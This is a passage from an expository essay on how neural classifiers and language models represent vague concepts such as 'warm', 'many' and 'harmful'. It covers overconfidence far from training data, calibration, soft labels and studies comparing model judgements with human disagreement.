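$$z = w \cdot h + b$$

This can be any number, so the logistic function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A $z$ of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a $z$ of 2 gives 0.88, and a $z$ of −2 gives 0.12. A network that chooses among several classes computes a $z_k$ for each class and applies the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_r e^{z_r}$, whose outputs add up to 1.

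The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors thought of concepts as regions. He proposed that natural concepts are convex, meaning that anything that lies between two members is also a member. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) notes that a learner that assigns every point to its nearest prototype produces convex regions. Directions and prototypes are in fact closely related. If a network compares the squared distances from $h$ to a prototype $p_1$ of the concept and a prototype $p_0$ of its opposite, the squares of $h$ cancel:

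$$\lVert h-p_0\rVert^2 - \lVert h-p_1\rVert^2 = 2(p_1-p_0)\cdot h + \lVert p_0\rVert^2 - \lVert p_1\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is again a direction and a constant, so a score along a direction works like a comparison of two prototypes. But the score depends only on how much nearer one prototype is than the other, even if both are very far away.

The gradation in a network's scores comes from the labels. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the network's score and $q$ is the share of similar training examples labelled "yes". The loss is lowest when $p = q$, so if people call 70% of such cases harmful, a well-fitted network gives them 0.7. The scores therefore estimate how often people say "yes", although their curve looks like the membership function of a fuzzy set.

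### A classifier for "comfortably warm"

Suppose a developer wants a heating system to learn the concept "comfortably warm". She asks many people to judge rooms between 5 and 22 °C, and the best fit to their answers is

$$s(T) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T-16}{2}\right).$$

This gives 0.004 at 5 °C, 0.5 at 16 °C, 0.88 at 20 °C and 0.95 at 22 °C, which is a reasonable way to represent a concept with a blurred lower boundary. At 60 °C, the temperature of a mild sauna, $z$ is 22 and the score is within about three parts in ten billion of 1, so the system classifies that room with far higher confidence than any room that people judged.

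The same function results from subtracting a temperature's squared distance to a warm prototype at 20 °C from its squared distance to a cold prototype at 12 °C, then dividing by 32. A temperature of 60 °C is 48 degrees from the cold prototype and 40 from the warm one. It resembles neither, but the function still gives $(48^2-40^2)/32 = 22$ because it depends only on the difference between the squared distances.

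A blurrier boundary would not help much. If people disagreed so widely that the fitted curve were $\sigma((T-16)/8)$, a room at 20 °C would score only 0.62, but a room at 60 °C would still score 0.996. The blur determines how fast the score rises near 16 °C and has no bearing on whether it should fall at higher temperatures.

The data don't determine that either. Multiplying $s(T)$ by $\sigma((30-T)/2)$ adds an upper limit around 30 °C. The new function differs from the old one by less than 0.02 between 5 and 22 °C, but at 60 °C it gives 0.0000003. So the judgements fit "warm enough" and "neither too cold nor too hot" almost equally well. This is the same underspecification as in the case of the anaesthetised patient, and both candidate concepts are vague.

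### Far from the training data

The heating system has a single input and no middle layers, so one might expect larger networks to do better. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of them does not. In a ReLU network, every unit is either on or off for a given input, and for each pattern of on and off the whole network reduces to one linear formula plus constants. There are finitely many patterns, and each applies in a convex region. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. A straight line can't leave a convex region and return to it, so from some point on $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good. There the value for class $k$ is

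$$z_k = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the logit of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly, so that class's softmax score approaches 1. The proof assumes that the classes have different slopes $v_k$, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up the pixel values of noise images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 8.1. Scaling by that much pushes pixel values beyond the permitted range, so the theorem does not apply directly to real pictures. Yet the same network's average confidence in its top class was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.825 on unscaled noise.

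When networks were also trained to give all classes equal scores on noise, their top score on noise fell to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes, and on house numbers to 0.263. But it was still 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs have the same style as the training images but show other kinds of things. This matters for a concept like harm, because a new kind of harm is likely to reach the system in an ordinary-looking report.

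Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, produce graded scores that behave differently. Like exemplar theories of concepts, these networks compare an input with stored examples. Each example's influence falls off as $e^{-\gamma d^2}$ with distance $d$. Far from every example, all classes get a value near zero, so the softmax gives them nearly equal scores. A heating system built like this would score 60 °C at about 0.5.

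Another remedy is to keep a probability distribution over the weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that doing this for the last layer alone keeps confidence below a limit less than 1. The limit can still be high. Suppose the heating system's slope has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Far above 16 °C, the score depends only on whether the slope is positive, which has a probability of 0.977, so the score levels off at that value. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) made the variance of the output grow with the cube of the distance from the data instead of the square. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean output, so the network becomes maximally unsure far from the data.

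In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with several kinds of shift, such as added noise or drawings in place of photographs. The less an input resembled the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant. This constant was roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the proportion of each label in the training data. The weights respond mainly to patterns that occur in training, so an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal in the later layers and the bias terms dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

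Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, consider both results correct in their own settings. When a network has few inputs and no limit on its outputs, the outputs tend to grow without limit. When it has many inputs and layers that rescale its signals, they tend to settle at a constant. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved part of this by showing that a single layer norm, a common type of rescaling layer, keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded however far the input is from the data. Their theorem concerns networks that predict a quantity, and a bounded output can still give a confident score, such as 0.993 if $z$ levels off at 5.

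Falling back on a constant may not be cautious either. If 2% of the incidents in a training set are harmful, a network that reverts to the mix of labels gives an unfamiliar incident a score of 0.02, which is a fairly confident "harmless". To get a safer default, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess gets an average reward of −3.5, so a network that falls back on its averages will abstain. The designer has to build this default in, and it only works for inputs unfamiliar enough to trigger the fallback.

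### What a score of 0.5 can mean

A score of 0.5 may reflect a borderline case, as with the locked room, or two rival concepts, as with the anaesthetised patient. A cruel joke may also score 0.5 because half the labellers are sure it is harmful and half are sure it is not, in which case the developer has to decide whose judgement counts. An incident report in a language that barely occurs in the training data may score 0.5 because the network has fallen back on a default, and the developer then needs to collect more data.

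Developers often check a classifier's calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases it scores at $p$, the share of true positives is also $p$:

$$P(Y=1 \mid s(X)=p) = p$$

A score of 0.5 can mean that a case is borderline or that the network can't classify a clear case, and calibration doesn't distinguish the two. If every group of labellers splits evenly on each of a hundred cases, and another hundred cases consist of fifty clearly harmful and fifty clearly harmless ones that the network can't tell apart, a score of 0.5 for all two hundred is perfectly calibrated.

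Trained networks tend to be overconfident, so they seldom give middling scores. In *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from imitation, the median top score of a CIFAR-10 network was above 0.99999. But depending on the dataset, between 2.4% and 13.4% of inputs lay close to the point where the answer would flip. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern when language models choose the next word. Hidden states in larger models were further from the boundaries between words on average, but the closest 5% were about as close as in smaller models. The paper attributes this to ambiguity in language.

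The usual correction for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides every $z$ by the same number (the name doesn't refer to room temperature). Dividing by 2 would lower the score of a 20 °C room from 0.88 to 0.73, but the 60 °C room would still get 0.99998. The scaling never changes the order of the cases.

Soft labels address overconfidence by preserving labellers' disagreement in the training data. Normally a developer takes a majority vote, so if 26 of 50 people call the locked room harmful, the network trains on the label "harmful". A soft label would instead be 0.52, the share of people who called it harmful. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the whole distribution of answers, because disagreement often reflects real differences in how people see a case. For example, labellers' demographics affect their judgements of politeness.

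There is some evidence that training on many people's labels for each example helps. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), image classifiers became more robust and better calibrated when trained on labels from about 51 people per image. The same paper criticises such studies for omitting a control called label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less extreme without asking anyone. Part of the gain might therefore come from the milder labels rather than from the human judgments they contain. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) partly answers this criticism. On images of digits, networks trained on people's soft labels matched human uncertainty more closely than networks trained on single labels, and notably more closely than those trained on synthetic soft labels.

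A soft label of 0.5 can reflect individual doubt, disagreement between people, or both. Asking the same people again would help to separate the two. If individuals change their answers, as McCloskey and Glucksberg found, the case is probably borderline for each of them. If they stick to opposite answers, they may have different concepts in mind, such as the physical, emotional and reputational harm that *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists among the meanings of "harmful". Soft labels also exist only for cases that people have judged, so they would improve the heating system's curve around 16 °C but would not change its score for 60 °C.

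Rival concepts call for an ensemble, several networks trained separately on the same data. If $H(p)$ is the entropy of a score in bits, which is 1 at a score of 0.5 and 0 at a score of 0 or 1, the uncertainty of the average score $\bar p$ splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + D$$

The sum measures the uncertainty within each of the $M$ networks, and the remainder $D$ measures their disagreement. Two networks that both score the locked room at 0.5 have one bit of uncertainty and no disagreement. If one has learned "causes injury" and the other "causes complaints", they score the anaesthetised patient at 1 and 0. The average score is again 0.5, so the total is still one bit, but all of it now comes from disagreement.

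This works only if the networks have learned different concepts, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that. Ten copies of the heating system would learn slightly different slopes and all rate 60 °C as acceptable. Rocha and colleagues found a similar failure in a test where the training data and the right type of rule together determined the answers to 56.3% of distant queries. Ensembles of networks got these queries wrong with high confidence. Methods that measure distance from the data rated the same queries as the most uncertain, even though the queries had definite answers. Some researchers therefore deliberately train networks to disagree.

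No such method can recover information that the network has already discarded. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), drawing on 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues, notes that different inputs can produce similar activations in the final layer. If an unfamiliar input produces activations like those of familiar borderline cases, any score computed from that layer will be similar for both. Pearce and colleagues thought that this overlap explained more failures than overconfidence far from the data did.

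### Graded concepts inside trained models

Since the last layer can lose information, some researchers look at the hidden states directly. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how language models represent the plausibility of events. Their sentences described events that were probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, subtracted one sentence's hidden state at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences. The resulting difference vector points from one category to the other.

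They then described every sentence by its position along three of these vectors, and fitted a logistic regression to predict how people's answers would split. They left each sentence out of the fitting when testing the prediction for it. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters. The numbers are the actual and predicted shares of people who call the event possible.

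| Event | People | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The average error over these six sentences is 8 percentage points using the difference vectors and 37 using the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, but the vectors also did better across all three sets of human judgements. Sentences that divided people tended to lie between the clusters of clear cases. The regression learned its thresholds and slopes from human answers. The model supplied only the arrangement of sentences, in which five days without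 sleep lies between five hours and five years, roughly where people would put it.

Information in a hidden state may play no part in what the model does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts an internal state as a representation if it carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, and doing so enables and helps to cause reliable behaviour. He discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained small classifiers called probes to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. The probes worked well at first, but when the researchers negated the statements, some did worse than chance. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in their training sentences, so probes can misgeneralise too. Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that their vectors affect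 behaviour. When they added the vector for impossibility to a smaller model's hidden states, the model's suggestions for measuring furniture changed from a tape measure to a telescope.

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether language models represent two values as further apart when a boundary, even a vague one, falls between them. People show a similar effect with sounds, which they often find easier to tell apart when the sounds belong to different categories. Cacioli examined six models with up to about nine billion parameters and found a clear jump in distance between 9 and 10 and a larger one between 99 and 100, where the number of digits changes. For temperatures from −20 to 100 °C, there was no such jump at about 22 °C, which the study used as the boundary between cold and hot. For temperature, a smooth scale fitted the hidden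 states of all six models better than a scale with a step. The test assumed a sharp step of fixed size, so it could have missed a more gradual change. Still, the result suggests that these models represent temperature as a continuum, and that any line between hot and cold appears only when a later stage has to choose a word.

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared familiar concepts with unfamiliar and contested ones. They first averaged the activations of two image classifiers over 100 images of each concept to get a typical pattern. Cats, dogs and cars produced consistent patterns, with cats closer to dogs than to cars. The classifiers had no class for microscope images or for rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, and these produced much less consistent patterns. The five most common predictions for them covered only 37% to 63% of the images,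 compared with 89% to 99% for the familiar classes. Images of Turkish roads differed measurably from the pattern for Indian roads, but images of standing cats matched the pattern for sleeping cats.

For language, Ponde and colleagues took 100 sentences per class and divided the average distance between classes by the average distance within them. A ratio of 1 means no separation. In the language model GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was 1.41 between computer science and Shakespeare, 1.36 between information security and the theory of computation, and 1.01 between hateful and other tweets about the 2020 US election. They conclude that separation broadly weakens as a distinction becomes less clear to people. BERT, an older model, does not quite follow this order, because it separated the two computing topics slightly more (1.51) than computer science and Shakespeare (1.49). Its ratio for the tweets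 was also 1.01.

Another possible explanation for the drop for hate speech is that the academic sentences differ in topic and vocabulary, while all the tweets are about the same election. Tweets for and against a candidate might be just as hard to separate by this measure, although people can usually tell them apart. The measure also averages over the whole embedding, which can hide a concept that occupies a single direction. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 independent directions with equal spread, and two classes differ along only one of them, by four standard deviations. The average distance between the classes then exceeds the distance within them by less than 1%, but a cutoff halfway between the two class averages along that direction would sort about 98% of cases correctly. Ponde and colleagues say that weak separation does not make classification impossible. To find out whether these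 models have a direction for hate speech, someone would have to search for one with matched sentences, as Lepori and colleagues did for plausibility.

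## Do language models draw the boundaries of vague concepts where people do?

Sotala hoped that a machine could learn human concepts if it learned in roughly the way people do. Language models learn differently, mostly by predicting text, so researchers have to measure how closely the models' concepts match ours. They can compare a model's internal representations with people's judgements, ask the model for its own judgements, or observe how it acts on a vague instruction. The same model can look quite human by one method and not at all human by another.

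### Everyday categories

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how typical several hundred things were of their categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised data from two of her studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's work, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared the data with the embeddings of more than 40 open language models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. They needed access to the embeddings, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

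They began by letting an algorithm sort the items' embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories, without showing it the categories. To compare the groups $U$ with the categories $V$, they used adjusted mutual information:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(U;V) - E}{\bar H - E}$$

Here $I(U;V)$ is the information an item's group gives about its category, and $E$ is the average of $I$ for random groups of the same sizes. $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the two groupings, the value $I$ would reach if they matched exactly. A score of 0 therefore means the groupings match no better than chance, and 1 means they are identical. The models averaged about 0.45 when the embeddings represented each word on its own, and about 0.55 at whichever layer did best. BERT-large, a small older model, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

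The other test concerned typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, for instance "robin" to "bird", and correlated these similarities with people's ratings. They used Spearman's $\rho$, which compares only the order of the items. Suppose that people rank five birds as robin, sparrow, eagle, chicken, penguin, from most to least typical, and that a model's order is sparrow, penguin, robin, chicken, eagle. The ranks differ by 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, and the squares of these differences add up to 18, so

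$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 0.1.$$

Most of the models' typicality rankings had correlations below 0.2 with people's, though BERT's reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best matched people's typicality judgments even less well than the embeddings of single words did. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but compress away much of the structure inside them.

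The word "boundaries" is slightly too strong, because the algorithm put every item into exactly one group. It would have to put a tomato entirely under fruit or entirely under vegetables, so the score could not show whether the tomato was a doubtful case. The low typicality scores don't show that the boundaries are wrong either, because how typical an item is of a category is a separate question from whether it belongs there.

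In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave the open model Llama 3 70B a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and studied the representation from which it produced the word "moon". With 24 worked examples in the prompt, the model produced the exact word 89% of the time. They also used these representations to assign each object to the category with the nearest prototype. This matched the human category for 91% of objects, compared with 78% using an older set of word embeddings. Finally, they used the representations to predict people's ratings on 52 scales, such as how fast or how large various animals are, with a median correlation of 0.817.

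Several differences in method help explain the gap. A word on its own can be ambiguous, like "bat", but a description usually picks out one concept. The worked examples also made the representations more stable. With one example, the pattern of similarities between concepts correlated at 0.800 with the pattern from 120 examples, and with 24 the correlation rose to 0.970. In the categorisation test, Xu and colleagues supplied the human categories, whereas the algorithm in the other study had to discover them. Xu and colleagues also asked about one feature at a time. Asking how fast a cheetah is gives a more definite question than asking how typical an animal it is, because typicality combines many features without specifying how much each one counts.

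So the two studies are compatible. Language models contain a good deal of information about how people organise things, but the plain distance between two words captures it poorly, much as an average over a whole embedding can hide a concept that occupies a single direction. The model still differed clearly from people. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, its representations predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would have achieved 33%, and the agreement between people suggests that about 68% was possible. The predictions were worst where people chose by colour or texture. Xu and colleagues also used only open models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

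In a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman, ChatGPT gave typicality ratings comparable to those of human participants, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. The study is one of several that Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) review in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*. Their own experiment tested finer categories and found low agreement between people and models. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs or pasta, and gave eight open models the same task. On average, a third of the expressions that the models produced never appeared in a large collection of Italian text. For example, the best model had learned that there are five-armed candelabra and applied the same Italian naming pattern to other numbers of arms, including thirteen, although the pattern is a poor guide to which candelabra exist.

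### "Many" and "slightly"

The categories in these experiments are mostly nouns, and the tests provide little evidence about borderline cases. Words such as "few" and "many" are easier to study there, because researchers can vary the number of objects and see where people's judgements change. In *VAQUUM* (2025), Wong, Nouwen and Gatt asked 203 people to use a slider to rate how accurately statements like "There are many apples in the image" described photographs that each showed 2 to 100 objects. They collected 20,300 ratings for 1,089 images. As the number of objects increased, average ratings went up for "many" and "a lot of" and down for "few" and "a few". The number of objects had the largest effect, but their size also mattered. Even a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants explained only about half of the variation in the ratings.

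Wong and colleagues then tested five models that process both images and text. They first measured the probability each model gave to each statement as an answer to a question about the number of objects. For two related models, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, the probabilities followed the human pattern fairly well, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.54 for "many" and "a lot of". Two of the others hardly distinguished between the words. The resemblance to people also disappeared when the models were asked to describe the image instead.

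Next, they asked the models to rate the statements from 0 to 100, in steps of five. The models that gave usable answers nearly always chose a number at one end of the scale or the other. The two LLaVA models also rated "some" highly whatever the count, perhaps because they treated it as meaning "at least one". The models' ratings were unrelated to the probabilities they had assigned to the same statements. For example, a LLaVA model became gradually more likely to say "many" as the number of objects rose, but its ratings of whether "many" was accurate were all-or-nothing. All five models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may do better. Still, testing a concept only by asking a model about it can mislead, because the model's answers may be much less graded than its use of the word.

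When a model acts on an instruction, it has to turn a vague word into something exact. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to divide architects' working time between three tasks. The instruction said they should spend more time on innovation and used one of ten adverbs to say how much more. Tabach ran each version 30 times and recorded the percentage the model chose.

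The ten words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50%, "moderately" produced 45%, and "dramatically" and "drastically" produced 70%. In another set of runs, the prompt also gave the current percentage. When it was 0% or 5%, the stronger words produced values about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. When it was 75%, all ten words produced 80%.

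Some of this is reasonable, because there is less room for a large increase at 75% and people also let context decide what "slightly" means. But at 89% the behaviour became erratic. The weaker words still produced small increases, but the model changed nothing in any of the runs with "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly". "Dramatically" led to no change in 29 runs out of 30, while "drastically" led to a change in 28, usually to about 91%. A user would probably not expect "dramatically" and "drastically" to give such different results.

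Tabach did not give the task to people, who might also treat "slightly" and "mildly" as synonyms. Tabach also did not test a version without an adverb, so 50% may be what this model chooses whenever someone asks for more. The experiment does show that a model can reduce a scale of words to a few steps when it turns them into an action, and that the user can't see where those steps are.

### "Harmful", "hate speech" and "landscaping"

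If a model draws the line for "many" in an odd place, it usually does little harm. But arguments over value-laden terms are often about where to draw the line. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Shira Gur-Arieh, Angelina Wang and Sina Fazelpour argue that language models tend to pick one reading of such a term where several would be legitimate, and bypass the discussion through which people normally settle the matter. They use "ambiguity" to cover vagueness as well, but two of the losses they describe roughly match the distinction between ambiguity and vagueness.

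Language models can apply one meaning of a word without mentioning the others. The American judge Kevin Newsom, deciding an insurance dispute, had to determine whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", and he asked a language model for the word's ordinary meaning. "Landscaping" can mean making land look better, maintaining its plants or altering the site more generally, so whether the trampoline counts depends on which meaning the contract uses. The model's answer was that it could count, with no mention of the other meanings. Differently worded prompts produced the opposite answer.

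A yes-or-no answer also hides which cases are borderline. In 2023 a school district in Iowa had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of checking every book by hand. The Bible contains passages that at least allude to such acts, but if the model answers only "yes" or "no", nobody who reads the resulting list can see that the Bible was a doubtful case. Joshua Deahl, a judge in Washington, D.C., asked a model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day (about 37 °C). He was testing a claim about common knowledge, and a plain answer may be enough for a case that clear. It would be less useful for a mild afternoon, when people might disagree.

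In the conceptual paper *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues take their evidence from other studies. Two of these found that different models apply different implicit definitions of "hate speech". In a third, from 2026, He and colleagues had a panel of models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For a principle about what benefits humanity, the models' verdicts differed on 85% of the scenarios. He and colleagues treat such disagreement as a fault and try to reduce it by rewriting the rules or restricting how models may interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity. They say that identical verdicts from all the models would only have made the problem harder to notice.

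To find out whether models diverge where people do, one needs a measure of how far a rule leaves its application open. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose one that depends on cases instead of on how vague a text sounds. Each rater says whether a rule permits a given case and whether it prohibits it. Averaging the first answer with the reverse of the second gives the rater a score $x$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. If $\bar x$ is the average over all raters, their disagreement about the case is

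$$d = 4\,\bar x\,(1-\bar x),$$

which is 0 if they all give the same definite answer and 1 if the average is 0.5. The ambiguity of the rule is the average of $d$ over the cases.

The measure $d$ splits exactly into doubt within each rater and differences between raters. For example, raters might judge whether a campus rule against "harmful speech" covers a cruel joke. If they all give the joke 0.5 because none of them can tell, $d$ is 1 and comes entirely from doubt within raters. If half give it 0 and half give it 1, $d$ is again 1 but comes entirely from differences between raters. A clearer boundary might help in the first case, but not in the second if the raters have different concepts of harm.

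Dong and colleagues wrote 20 rules on campus speech and took 20 real controversies as cases. For each rule they recruited 30 American adults, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. They also had a language model invent varied stakeholders, such as an administrator and a student activist, and had another model answer for each of them. The simulated raters' ranking of the rules by ambiguity correlated at 0.48 with the human raters' ranking. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each rule was worked much worse. On another set of rules, designed so that some sounded clear but would divide people, asking directly ranked the rules in almost the reverse of the right order.

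A correlation of 0.48 on 20 rules in one domain is only moderate, but the difference between the methods fits the result for "many". The models seem to contain some information about where people will disagree. It shows up when the models apply a rule to many particular cases from different points of view, but largely not when they are asked for a general verdict.

### The same tree every time

Someone who distrusts one model's reading of a vague concept might ask a few other models, but how much this helps depends on how much their answers vary. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers to that request, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single word made up at least 80% of the answers.

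For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with examples listed by American students in a study published in 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the models gave their most common answer 69% of the time, while 36% of the students gave the most common first response. For trees, only 31% of the students began with oak. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for free word associations. On its measure of variety, people scored 38.4 and three open models scored 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4.

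Part of the narrowness comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Parikh tested several open models whose developers had published versions from the intermediate stages of this training. The models moved most towards the common answers when developers trained them on examples of good replies. Before any assistant training, the models already ranked the common answer above its main rivals in 56% to 68% of the categories.

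Parikh's findings do not show that all models share one idea of harm. Asking a model to name a tree tests which example it gives first, and an oak is such a clear case that the answer doesn't show where the model draws the category's boundary. When Parikh asked for a virtue, the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23% of responses, making virtue one of the most varied categories. Models also disagreed with each other in the findings on hate speech and on Anthropic's principles. Parikh's findings do give a reason to be careful with agreement between models. If five assistants give the same verdict on a joke, they may all be repeating one habit from training, which is weaker evidence than the same verdict from five people who thought about it separately.

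### Recognising a borderline case and treating it as one

These results do not distinguish between two abilities, and a system can have one without the other. A system recognises borderline cases if its internal states or behaviour distinguish cases people disagree about from cases they agree on. It treats a case as borderline if it then acts differently, for instance by saying that the case could go either way, asking what the user meant or passing the decision to someone else.

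There is fairly good evidence that language models can recognise borderline cases. Lepori and colleagues could predict from a model's hidden states how people would split over whether an event was possible. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 14 studies in which people had labelled texts to test whether models are less reliable on the texts that people find hard. It held out one human coder at a time and compared the models' labels with that person's. Agreement dropped sharply on texts that divided the human coders, and the models also disagreed with each other much more on those texts. Language models therefore become unreliable at least roughly where people disagree.

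Much of this evidence is available only to researchers who compare many models or look inside one. A user sees one answer from one model, and that answer seldom shows any doubt. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), models classified data about software projects and could choose the label "unclear". Llama chose it for 9% of the items, Mistral for 2% and Claude Sonnet for 1%. The models almost never chose it for the items that people had marked as unclear. Models that could explore the project files also avoided the label. The paper suggests that access to more material may have made them confident enough to pick a category. More material often would not have helped, because many of the disputes arose from overlapping categories or from instructions that gave no threshold, such as how much documentation is enough.

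*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) argues that such confidence is a defect, not a sensible response to hard cases. The paper asked several models what an automatic checker of AI agents could verify. On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. On borderline cases agreement fell sharply, and the models gave confident, opposite answers. Each model also leaned one way, with some tending to claim that too much was checkable and others too little. The paper argues that models that were merely unsure would hedge and would not lean either way.

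But the instructions forbade hedging, so the models could not express doubt. The same pattern would arise among people who share a vague concept and have to answer yes or no. One person might call a confinement harmful from 30 minutes on, and another from 40. They would agree about five minutes and about five hours but disagree about the room locked for 35 minutes, and the first would consistently lean towards "harmful". Neither would be mistaken, as long as nothing about the case settles the question.

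Whether the models' answers are errors therefore depends on the subject. Whether a computer program can check something is often a technical question with a correct answer, and when it is, at least one of two opposite verdicts is wrong. The question of whether a joke is harmful enough to remove may have no correct answer. The paper also argues that, in both situations, a model that changes its verdict when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning is not tracking any property of the case. This is a fair complaint, although the people in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study also changed their minds about doubtful cases when asked again.

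### When a decisive answer is better

A model that hedged on every vague word would be useless, because nearly all words are vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that models often have to choose one interpretation to help at all. For example, someone who asks for slightly more time on innovation wants a number, and a moderator has to either leave a post up or take it down. In a borderline case, no further fact would show that the model chose the wrong side, so a decisive answer can't be faulted as false.

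A fixed line also has advantages. A rule that confinement counts as harmful from 30 minutes has an arbitrary cutoff, but it treats everyone alike and lets people know in advance what counts as harmful. American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it forbids. Vague wording may not even help people compromise, although politicians often assume it does. Dong and colleagues applied their measure to four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria and found that ambiguous proposals were no better at winning support from both sides. In a British experiment with AI-written statements, fewer participants strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and about as many disagreed.

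The remaining complaint is that somebody has to draw the line, and with a language model it is hard to say who did. A judge who decides what "landscaping" means gives reasons, and the losing side can appeal. The Iowa district got its verdicts with no reasons and no way to appeal. Models also answer the same question for very many people, who tend to take a polished reply as final. These are objections to leaving the decision to the model, and they would hold even if it drew the line exactly where most people would.

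How models are scored also pushes them towards decisiveness. Suppose that 52% of people call the locked room harmful, and that a test gives one point for agreeing with a randomly chosen person and nothing for "unclear". Answering "harmful" then earns 0.52 points on average, so a model that wants nothing but points should never admit that the case is close. If a wrong answer cost four points, as in the scheme that Kang and colleagues used for unfamiliar images, the model would do better to answer only when it expected at least 80% of people to agree:

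$$p - 4(1-p) \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge 0.8.$$

The designer thus decides how wide the zone of doubt should be. A penalty of nine points would move the threshold to 90%.

Dave Willner, who has worked on content policy, describes a way to get definite answers for most posts and still find the doubtful ones. The model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who wrote the policy, who may find that the text needs revising. With five paraphrases and independent verdicts, about 94% of posts with an even chance of removal under each wording would reach a person, compared with about 5% of posts that the model would remove 99% of the time. The method fails if the model draws a firm line where the policy leaves the question open, because the verdicts will then agree under every wording and a doubtful post will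 look like a clear case.

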